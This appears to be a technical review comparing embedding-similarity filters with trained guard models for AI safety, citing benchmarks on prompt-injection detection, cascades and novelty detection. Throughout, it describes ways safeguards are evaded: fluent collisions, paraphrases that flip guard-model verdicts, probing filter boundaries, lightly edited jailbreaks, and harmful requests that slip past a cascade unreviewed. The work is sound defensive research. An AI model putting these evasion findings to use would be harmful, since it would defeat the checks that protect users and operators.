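| Readability check | 4.6% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 79 ms |
| Agreement among three encoders | 31.3% | 36.1% | 98.6% | 21 ms |
| Secret text added before encoding | 37.5% | 61.4% | 100% | None |
| Language model as judge | 72.3% | 69.5% | 100% | 4,440 ms |
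| Check of the stored text itself | 82.0% | 95.6% | 98.2% | 0.02 ms |

On fluent entries, the readability check did no better than rejecting 5% at random. It measured how predictable each text was to a language model, and fluent text is predictable whether or not it is meant to deceive. Song and colleagues found the same limit in 2020. A filter that removed 90% of their nonsensical collisions discarded at most 5.2% of real text, but one that removed 90% of the most natural-looking collisions discarded between 13.7% and 94.9% of it. Gupta and colleagues tested a trained gibberish detector, which rejected all of their unreadable queries and only 1.0% to 4.4% of ordinary ones. They hadn't designed those queries to get past the detector, so it would probably do worse against an adversary who knows about it. The readability check still removes obvious nonsense and takes little compute.

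A second encoder helps most when its training differs from the first one's. None of Song and colleagues' collisions for a BERT paraphrase model worked on RoBERTa, which had different pretraining, but 39% to 65% worked on another copy of BERT. Requiring three encoders to agree, however, blocked only about a third of the fluent cache entries. Separately trained encoders may give wrong scores to different kinds of gibberish, but they all give high scores to texts that share a subject and most of their wording. A deny-list with two encoders should block an input if either flags it, and an allow-list should pass one only if both accept it. Both rules reject more harmless inputs, so the developer needs to calibrate the encoders together.

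The last method in the table checks the text of a stored question after it matches a new question by similarity. The program removes parts of the stored question and measures the similarity again. For a genuine paraphrase, removing a part usually lowers the similarity. If the similarity rises, the removed part may serve another purpose, so the program checks whether it influenced the stored answer and rejects the match if it did. This takes very little time because the cache computes the vectors of the shortened versions in advance.

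Another experiment supports the idea that the text contains evidence the vectors lack. A classifier trained on the two questions' embeddings blocked 61.5% of the harder fluent entries, compared with 24.0% for the cosine threshold. A classifier that used three measurements from the text check blocked 96.7%. Zhang, Yao and colleagues also tried five attacks adapted to their defence. The strongest succeeded in 8.7% of cases, down from 58.7% without the defence.

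These figures don't transfer directly to a safety filter. When a cache rejects 5% of valid matches, the system only has to generate those answers again, but a prompt filter with the same false-positive rate would block one in 20 harmless requests. The method also looks for text added to a stored question, whereas most filters compare a new input with anchors the operator wrote. A topic gate could also score the parts of a request separately, which might expose off-topic requests with added domain terms, but this is untested.

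### Disciplined Diffusion

In *Disciplined Diffusion*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues describe a defence for image generators that compares each prompt with groups of its nearest harmful and harmless examples, 11 neighbours by default, rather than relying on a single pairwise threshold. A small trained network turns the two comparisons into a safety score. An adversary who moves a prompt away from one harmful example may still leave it closer to the harmful group than to the harmless one.

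When a prompt scores poorly, the system still generates the image but blurs the areas most closely associated with the harmful neighbours. This is meant to deny adversaries the clear yes-or-no signal they use to locate a filter's boundary. However, a blurred area can reveal that the filter has reacted, and the researchers didn't test how much a persistent user could learn from it.

On four collections of sexual prompts, some written to get past filters, the defense reduced the number of exposed body parts that a detector found by 96.7% to 99.7% compared with an unprotected generator. The standard safety checker reduced it by 71.2% to 74.7%, and SafeGen, the strongest competitor, by 92.7% to 99.4%.

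Other results in the same paper are less impressive:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Full system in the main comparison, one collection | 99.5% reduction |
| Full system in the test of its components, same collection | 92.8% reduction |
| Without the network that rearranges CLIP's vectors | 83.2% reduction |
| Similarity stage alone, blocking every flagged prompt | 74.5% reduction |
| Prompts whose images the safety checker still judged harmful, all collections and thresholds | 14% to 24% |

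The similarity stage flagged 98% to 99% of the prompts written to get past filters, so it's unclear why blocking all flagged prompts reduced exposed body parts by only 74.5%. The results do suggest that the group comparison isn't enough without the blurring. Images for ordinary captions matched their descriptions almost as well as before, but the paper gives no flag rate for harmless prompts, including those that resemble harmful ones. The test prompts came from existing collections, so the high reduction rates don't measure resistance to an attacker who adapts to this system.

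### Weaknesses that guard models share

Similarity filters have some specific weaknesses because they reduce a text to one vector and compare it with fixed anchors. Two texts with nearly the same vector must get nearly the same score, and a single bad anchor can change decisions as soon as it enters the bank. A guard model processes the whole input before deciding and has no anchors, although an adversary who can tamper with its training data may influence it more slowly. Sticky tokens are another weakness of embeddings.

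Guard models are also vulnerable to inputs chosen to fool them, and an attacker can find their boundaries through repeated attempts. Their scores can change even with ordinary rewording. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, had a small language model write responses and paraphrase them, then gave both versions to six open guard models. One model rated a polite refusal 0.98 for safety and a differently worded refusal 0.41.

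Among responses that a guard model had confidently rated unsafe, 36% to 75% had at least one paraphrase that it labelled safe. Among responses it had confidently rated safe, at most 0.8% had a paraphrase that it labelled unsafe. The 36% to 75% may partly reflect changes in meaning, because the same small language model wrote the paraphrases and checked that they were equivalent. A response was also counted if any of its paraphrases changed the label, so these figures overstate how often a single paraphrase would succeed.

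Pinneri and Louizos then trained each guard model to give all paraphrases of a response similar scores. The average rate of label changes fell from 28–51% to 7–25%, and accuracy on a separate safety test rose slightly for five of the six models. The improvement was less consistent for unfamiliar styles such as legal language. For two of the models, label changes became more common among responses they had confidently rated safe.

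This training used ordinary paraphrases. Adversarial training goes further by finding inputs that fool the current model and adding them to the training data with the correct labels. NIST considers it one of the most promising defences but notes that it can reduce accuracy on normal inputs. Developers could apply it to an encoder or to a classifier trained on embeddings. If a filter's encoder is fixed, they can only add the inputs that fooled it as anchors. Each new anchor covers the area around it and may cause new false alarms.

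### Testing against someone who adapts

NIST warns that stronger attackers have often broken published defences that researchers had tested against weak ones. A developer should give testers full knowledge of the filter and its extra checks, and let them adapt after each failure. Alongside ordinary recall, the developer should report the share of harmful goals that testers achieved within a fixed number of attempts. Testers should count an input as a bypass only if it passes the filter and still achieves its harmful purpose.

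## Comparing similarity filters with trained guard models and deciding their role

A fair comparison between a similarity filter and a guard model uses the same inputs, false-positive rate and hardware for both. Few published comparisons meet all three conditions, and most test a classifier trained on embeddings, whose success doesn't carry over to a plain cosine rule.

### Early classifiers on embeddings

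Ayub and Majumdar trained classifiers on the embeddings of 467,057 prompts, 23.5% of them malicious, in *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks* (2024). The best was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, with an AUROC of 0.764 and an F1 of 0.868. Three detectors fine-tuned from DeBERTa had an AUROC of only 0.500 to 0.531, but their F1 of 0.837 to 0.860 was close to the random forest's.

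These F1 scores barely measure how well the detectors catch attacks. The DeBERTa detectors' precision was close to 76.5%, the share of harmless prompts in the data, which suggests that their F1 was calculated with harmless prompts as the positive class. A detector that flagged nothing would then score 0.867. The random forest's figures are consistent with each other if its precision and recall are averages over both classes and its AUROC was calculated from yes-or-no decisions. In that case, it caught about 56% of malicious prompts and wrongly flagged about 4% of harmless ones. Ayub and Majumdar don't report latency.

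Zheng, Rana and Stolcke (2024), in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings*, trained the encoder too. They trained a small version of BERT, with 67 million parameters, to place texts from the same harm category closer together and texts from different categories further apart. A classifier then labelled the resulting vectors. On 1,037 prompts from AEGIS, a safety dataset by NVIDIA, the system reached an F1 of 0.89. The guard model WildGuard has the same published score, and the best version of Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, has 0.85. However, Zheng and colleagues had removed prompts with ambiguous labels, and the published scores probably include those prompts.

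Training the encoder on all of the data instead of a fifth raised F1 from 0.816 to 0.872. The paper's system had a measured time of about 0.05 seconds per input, compared with more than 160 seconds for Llama Guard. A model with 7 billion parameters should take well under a second on suitable hardware, so the comparison mostly reflects a poor installation of Llama Guard.

### Reflex-Guard

*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) compares seven classifiers on embeddings from bge-small, an encoder with 33 million parameters. About half of the 30,568 prompts are harmful. The table shows results for four of the classifiers on test data that resembles the training data. Each classifier flags a prompt when the estimated probability of harm is at least 0.25. The times are averages for the whole process on a Tesla T4, an inexpensive graphics processor.

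| Classifier | Recall | Precision | AUROC | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HistGradientBoosting (decision trees) | 95.9% | 95.2% | 0.990 | 70 ms |
| LightGBM (decision trees) | 95.8% | 95.1% | 0.990 | 55 ms |
| Logistic regression | 94.7% | 93.6% | 0.984 | 53 ms |
| Nearest neighbours, k = 5 | 86.0% | 96.3% | 0.969 | 89 ms |

The paper's summary reports 95.9% recall at 37.6 milliseconds, but no single classifier achieved both. HistGradientBoosting achieved the recall, while the time is for LightGBM and excludes overheads such as data conversion. With LightGBM, the slowest 1% of requests took about 285 milliseconds or more. The summary's figure of 255 milliseconds for Llama Guard 2 comes from earlier work on different hardware.

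The nearest-neighbour filter in the last row is the closest to a similarity filter. For vectors of length 1, the squared straight-line distance is 2 − 2 cos(a, b), so the nearest neighbours are the same as with cosine. This filter missed 14.0% of harmful prompts, against 4.1% for HistGradientBoosting. Part of the gap comes from a different operating point. With five equal votes, a threshold of 0.25 requires two harmful neighbours, and judging by the precision figures, the filter flagged fewer harmless prompts (about 3.3% against 4.8%). But its AUROC is also lower, so the threshold can't explain the whole gap.

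Logistic regression closes most of that gap, even though it learns only a constant and one weight per coordinate of the encoder's vectors from the labels. It is also faster here because it calculates one weighted sum instead of searching thousands of stored vectors, but a better search program could remove that difference.

The high scores partly depend on where the prompts came from. All the harmful training prompts came from Anthropic's collection of test attacks, and all the harmless ones came from AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions. A classifier can therefore score well by recognizing the style of each collection. Ahmed and colleagues tested HistGradientBoosting on 60 prompts that put a harmful request in an innocent-looking frame, and it caught none. When they lowered the threshold, it caught 45 at 0.04 and all 60 at 0.03.

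They report no false alarms at 0.03, because the highest score among 2,000 harmless prompts was 0.027. That margin is very small, and they chose the threshold after seeing the attacks. The 0.027 maximum also conflicts with the table. If no harmless prompt scored higher, the classifier would have raised no false alarms at 0.25 either, and its precision would have been 100%.

### A classifier on a model's internal layers

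*LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents SIREN, a detector that uses the internal values of a general-purpose language model. SIREN averages each layer's values over all tokens and trains a simple linear classifier on each layer to find the values most useful for detecting harm. It then gives more weight to the layers whose classifiers performed best and passes the selected values to a small neural network. SIREN adds only 14 million trainable parameters to a model with 4 billion.

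Jiao and colleagues compared SIREN with guard models that other developers had fine-tuned from the same language models. The table shows F1 averaged over both classes and seven safety datasets.

| Language model | SIREN | Guard model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 85.6% | 81.7% (Qwen3Guard) |
| Llama3.2-1B | 85.7% | 70.7% (Llama Guard 3) |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.7% | 83.4% (Qwen3Guard) |
| Llama3.1-8B | 86.3% | 77.0% (Llama Guard 3) |

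SIREN had an advantage because its training included examples from all seven datasets, so it could learn how each one defines harm. But it also did better on a dataset it wasn't trained on, which contains reasoning written by three other models. Its average lead there was 11.2% for the largest models.

SIREN is a trained classifier that doesn't use cosine similarity. It needs a single pass through the language model, while guard models usually write out their verdict token by token. Jiao and colleagues estimate that SIREN takes about a quarter of the computation, but they counted arithmetic operations and didn't measure time. SIREN could add very little computation if the service already runs the same language model to answer requests.

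### Current guard models

In June 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis compared guard models in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of them, though Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently. Its *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* uses 7,232 prompts from three public datasets and weights each dataset equally in the average F1. It measures latency one request at a time, with every model except OpenAI's hosted service running on B200-class processors. Those processors are far more powerful than the T4 used for Reflex-Guard's figures, so the two sets of latencies aren't comparable.

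Artificial Analysis found no single best guard model, because some catch more harm but also block more harmless prompts. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* tested 14 guard models on 79,331 samples and found a highest recall of 83.97%, which means even that model missed about 16% of the harmful samples. It was a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen's guard model, and it had higher recall than larger models.

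Guard models can also fail badly on types of harm that their training didn't cover. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese security company Sangfor keeps retraining its guard model. The table shows F1 on two public datasets and on two topics that Sangfor's original model handled poorly.

| Guard model | Aegis 2.0 | XSTest | Help with gambling | Territorial misinformation |
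|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 85.8% | 90.1% | 63.2% | 21.2% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 85.8% | 92.6% | 84.2% | 10.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 76.9% | 87.3% | 28.8% | 0.9% |
| Sangfor, original | 86.5% | 79.7% | 52.4% | 21.6% |
| Sangfor, after six updates | 86.6% | 82.7% | 98.2% | 99.1% |

The comparison favours Sangfor because Sangfor chose the topics and trained its model on them. The definition of misinformation about territory also depends on the operator's policy, and the other models were never trained on Sangfor's policy. Still, a good score on public datasets doesn't show that a guard model will enforce a particular operator's rules.

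### Rankings outside the training data

In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) trained several detectors on the same 694 prompts, then tested them on similar prompts and on three unfamiliar collections. One detector is a logistic regression on bge-small embeddings, and another uses only the frequencies of words and word pairs. They also fine-tuned the language models DeBERTa and RoBERTa, and tested LLM Guard, a ready-made detector, without retraining it. The table shows recall at a 5% false-positive rate.

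| Detector | Similar to training data | Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | Injections and harmless look-alikes | Standard injection test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 62.5% | 27.8% | 54.5% | 15.5% |
| Classifier on embeddings | 71.4% | 41.5% | 9.6% | 23.6% |
| DeBERTa | 94.5% | 52.2% | 60.0% | 29.3% |
| RoBERTa | 95.7% | 58.3% | 34.8% | 30.8% |
| LLM Guard | 27.4% | 20.6% | 0.3% | 33.3% |

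The embedding classifier did better than the word-frequency detector on three of the four tests but much worse on the look-alikes, which contain typical attack words. On that test, the word-frequency detector probably benefited from chance differences in vocabulary between the two collections, so its success may not carry over to real traffic.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the embedding classifier's recall was 50.8% on familiar data and 18.7%, 1.4% and 6.3% on the three unfamiliar collections. Even these figures are optimistic, because Akinrele and Gowda chose the thresholds using the test results. DeBERTa's recall on the look-alikes is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points across three training samples. All these detectors were trained on only 694 prompts and might improve with more data, so the table is better evidence that rankings change than of how good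 each method can be.

These results don't include a plain cosine rule, but such a rule isn't trained, so it can't learn to ignore alarming words. Anyone comparing a filter with a guard model should therefore test both on several unfamiliar datasets.

### The case for similarity filters

The best argument for a similarity filter is that it is inexpensive to run and easy to update and inspect. An operator can run a small encoder on ordinary hardware without sending users' prompts to an outside company. If the application already embeds each request to search a document collection, comparing that vector with a few hundred anchors adds almost no computation. When a new attack appears, the operator can add it to the anchor bank within minutes, without labelled data or training. When the filter blocks a request, it can show which anchor matched, so a reviewer can check the decision and correct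 the bank.

Speed is a good reason to use a similarity filter, but it is an equally good reason to use a trained classifier on embeddings. In Reflex-Guard, classification with LightGBM took 38 milliseconds before overheads, of which encoding took 35, so replacing LightGBM with a cosine rule would save very little. Larger models can also be fast when they don't write out an answer. According to *SingGuard NSFA 2B GGUF*, small classifiers attached to an existing language model detect harm in about 50 milliseconds, which is about the same as kNNGuard.

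Similarity filters can be updated quickly by adding an anchor, which is a real advantage. Sangfor's automated process takes 16 to 24 hours to retrain its guard model for a new threat, and the manual process it replaced took 40 to 90 hours. But a new anchor covers only inputs that the encoder places near it, and Ming and colleagues argue that systems that store past attacks generalize weakly to variants. An anchor about gambling also raises the scores of harmless requests on the subject, such as questions about avoiding gambling, along with those of harmful ones. Sangfor includes harmless requests like these in its training data for each new topic, which teaches the model to separate intent from topic.

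A similarity filter's decisions are also traceable, at least when it uses the closest anchor or a few neighbours, because those anchors determine the result. A guard model can write a justification, as Sangfor's does, but the text may not describe what caused its verdict. The filter's anchor doesn't explain why the two texts scored alike, though, which may be because of shared wording or similar length.

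Scarce labels, frequent policy changes, and a need for traceability are reasons to prefer a cosine rule to a trained classifier. If none of these applies, a classifier trained on the same embeddings is usually better.

### A similarity filter before a guard model

An operator who can't afford to run a guard model on every request can use a cascade, in which a cheap filter selects the requests that the guard model checks. According to *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, OpenAI similarly uses smaller, faster classifiers to select which content its slower reasoning model assesses.

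Suppose a service receives one million requests, 0.1% of them harmful. The similarity filter has 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 10%. The guard model has 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 1%. If their errors are independent, the cascade works out as follows:

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Sent to the guard model | 950 | 99,900 |
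| Blocked | 855 | 999 |

In the cascade, the guard model checks 100,850 requests instead of a million. On its own, it would catch 900 harmful requests but also block 9,990 harmless ones. The cascade catches 45 fewer harmful requests, but it cuts the guard model's work by about 90% and false alarms by 90%.

If the filter takes c₁ milliseconds, the guard model takes c₂, and 10.085% of requests go to the guard model, the average time per request is c₁ + 0.10085 c₂. If c₁ is 40 and c₂ is 250, the average is about 65 milliseconds. Requests that go to the guard model take 290 milliseconds, 40 more than they would without the filter.

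The assumption of independent errors matters much more for harmless requests than for harmful ones. The filter misses 50 harmful requests and the guard model would miss 100, so the cascade must catch between 850 and 900. It catches 850 if the two groups don't overlap, and 900 if the guard model would also miss every request that the filter misses.

The cascade could block ten times as many harmless requests as the table shows. The guard model's 1% false-alarm rate is an average over all harmless traffic, but the filter sends it only the requests that resemble known attacks. If it wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless ones, which is one guard model's rate on harmless XSTest prompts, the cascade would block about 4,800 harmless requests. If all of the guard model's false alarms fell within this group, the cascade would block 9,990, as many as the guard model would block alone.

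The 50 harmful requests that the filter misses never reach the guard model, so a better guard model wouldn't catch them and reviewing its decisions wouldn't reveal them. Random checks are inefficient because these 50 are spread among 899,150 requests that passed. A sample of 9,000 would have only about a 40% chance of containing even one. The operator needs a separate set of labelled harmful requests to measure the filter's recall. The operator could also run the guard model on the remaining traffic later, when nobody is waiting for an answer. OpenAI sometimes runs its reasoning model this way so that the company can still step in after the user has received a reply. Checking the remaining traffic catches more harm but gives up the filter's saving in computation.

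The 95% recall is the weakest part of the example. Akinrele and Gowda also measured their embedding classifier at the 10% false-positive rate assumed here. The next table uses their figures for the filter and keeps the guard model's recall at 90%.

| Test data for the filter | Filter's recall | Harmful requests caught | Never reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 95.0% | 855 | 50 |
| Similar to training data | 85.6% | 770 | 144 |
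| Unfamiliar harmful requests | 52.7% | 474 | 473 |
| Standard injection test | 41.0% | 369 | 590 |
| Injections and look-alikes | 16.8% | 151 | 832 |

A cascade that performs very well on familiar attacks could therefore catch less than a fifth of the harmful content in an unfamiliar setting, while the guard model alone would catch 90%. An operator should put a similarity filter before the guard model only after measuring the filter's recall on attacks from sources not used to build it. If a single miss could be serious, the guard model should check everything.

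### Near-duplicates of known attacks

Cosine similarity is more reliable for detecting text that closely resembles a stored example. People often copy published jailbreaks and change a few words. Sensitivity to wording makes cosine similarity a poor measure of meaning, but it helps detect these copies because they share most of their words with the original.

A filter for this purpose can run beside the guard model, using a high threshold and blocking requests on its own. The guard model still checks everything else, so it may catch near-duplicates that the filter misses. Suppose such a filter catches 300 of the 1,000 harmful requests in the earlier example and has a false-positive rate of 0.01%. If errors are independent, the two checks together catch 930 instead of 900, and the filter adds about 100 false alarms. The gain would be smaller if the guard model already recognizes most known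 attacks.

The filter is therefore most useful between the discovery of an attack and the next update of the guard model. The operator can add the attack as an anchor immediately and remove it after the guard model is retrained. To be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is at most 0.01%, the operator would need to test about 30,000 confirmed harmless requests and find none above the threshold. With fewer requests, it's safer to send matches to a person or another check than to block them.

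Simpler methods can do part of this job. Exact matching finds unchanged copies, and lexical overlap finds lightly edited ones. Ahmed and colleagues used an overlap threshold of 0.85 to remove near-copies from 1,000 jailbreaks, leaving 968. Embeddings add most when the edits replace words with close synonyms. A small edit can also make a harmful request harmless, so short anchors need more care than long jailbreak texts.

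### Finding unfamiliar traffic

Sangfor uses cosine to find requests that are unlike anything in its guard model's training data. For each conversation x, the system calculates a novelty score:

s(x) = (1/k) Σ (1 − cos(x, xᵢ))

The sum runs over the k = 10 nearest training examples, so s is the average cosine distance to them. The system scores every training example against the rest of the training data and sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of those scores, so about 1% of traffic that resembles the training data will exceed it. Many near-copies in the training data would lower the threshold and raise that share, because each copy has very close neighbours.

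One percent of a million conversations is 10,000, too many for people to read. The system therefore groups the unusual conversations and sends a group to Sangfor's security team only when it contains at least 30 conversations. The team decides whether the group is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what customers ask about, or noise. After each update of the guard model, the system recalculates the threshold using the new training data, so a topic the model has learned no longer counts as unfamiliar.

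Cosine similarity suits this task because a new topic usually changes the vocabulary and subject, which both strongly affect embeddings. A wrong score wastes a reviewer's time but doesn't block a user. Ming and colleagues don't report how many new threats the novelty score found, and they say that customers are the main source of reports about missing categories. The whole process handled 14 of 15 new threats in two months without handing them over to the security team, but this is not evidence that the novelty score works.

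The score can miss harmful requests on familiar subjects because these requests have close neighbours in the training data. A rare attack may also never reach 30 examples. Sangfor's security team collects new jailbreak techniques from customer feedback, its own test attacks, research papers and security forums, and doesn't rely on the score to find them.
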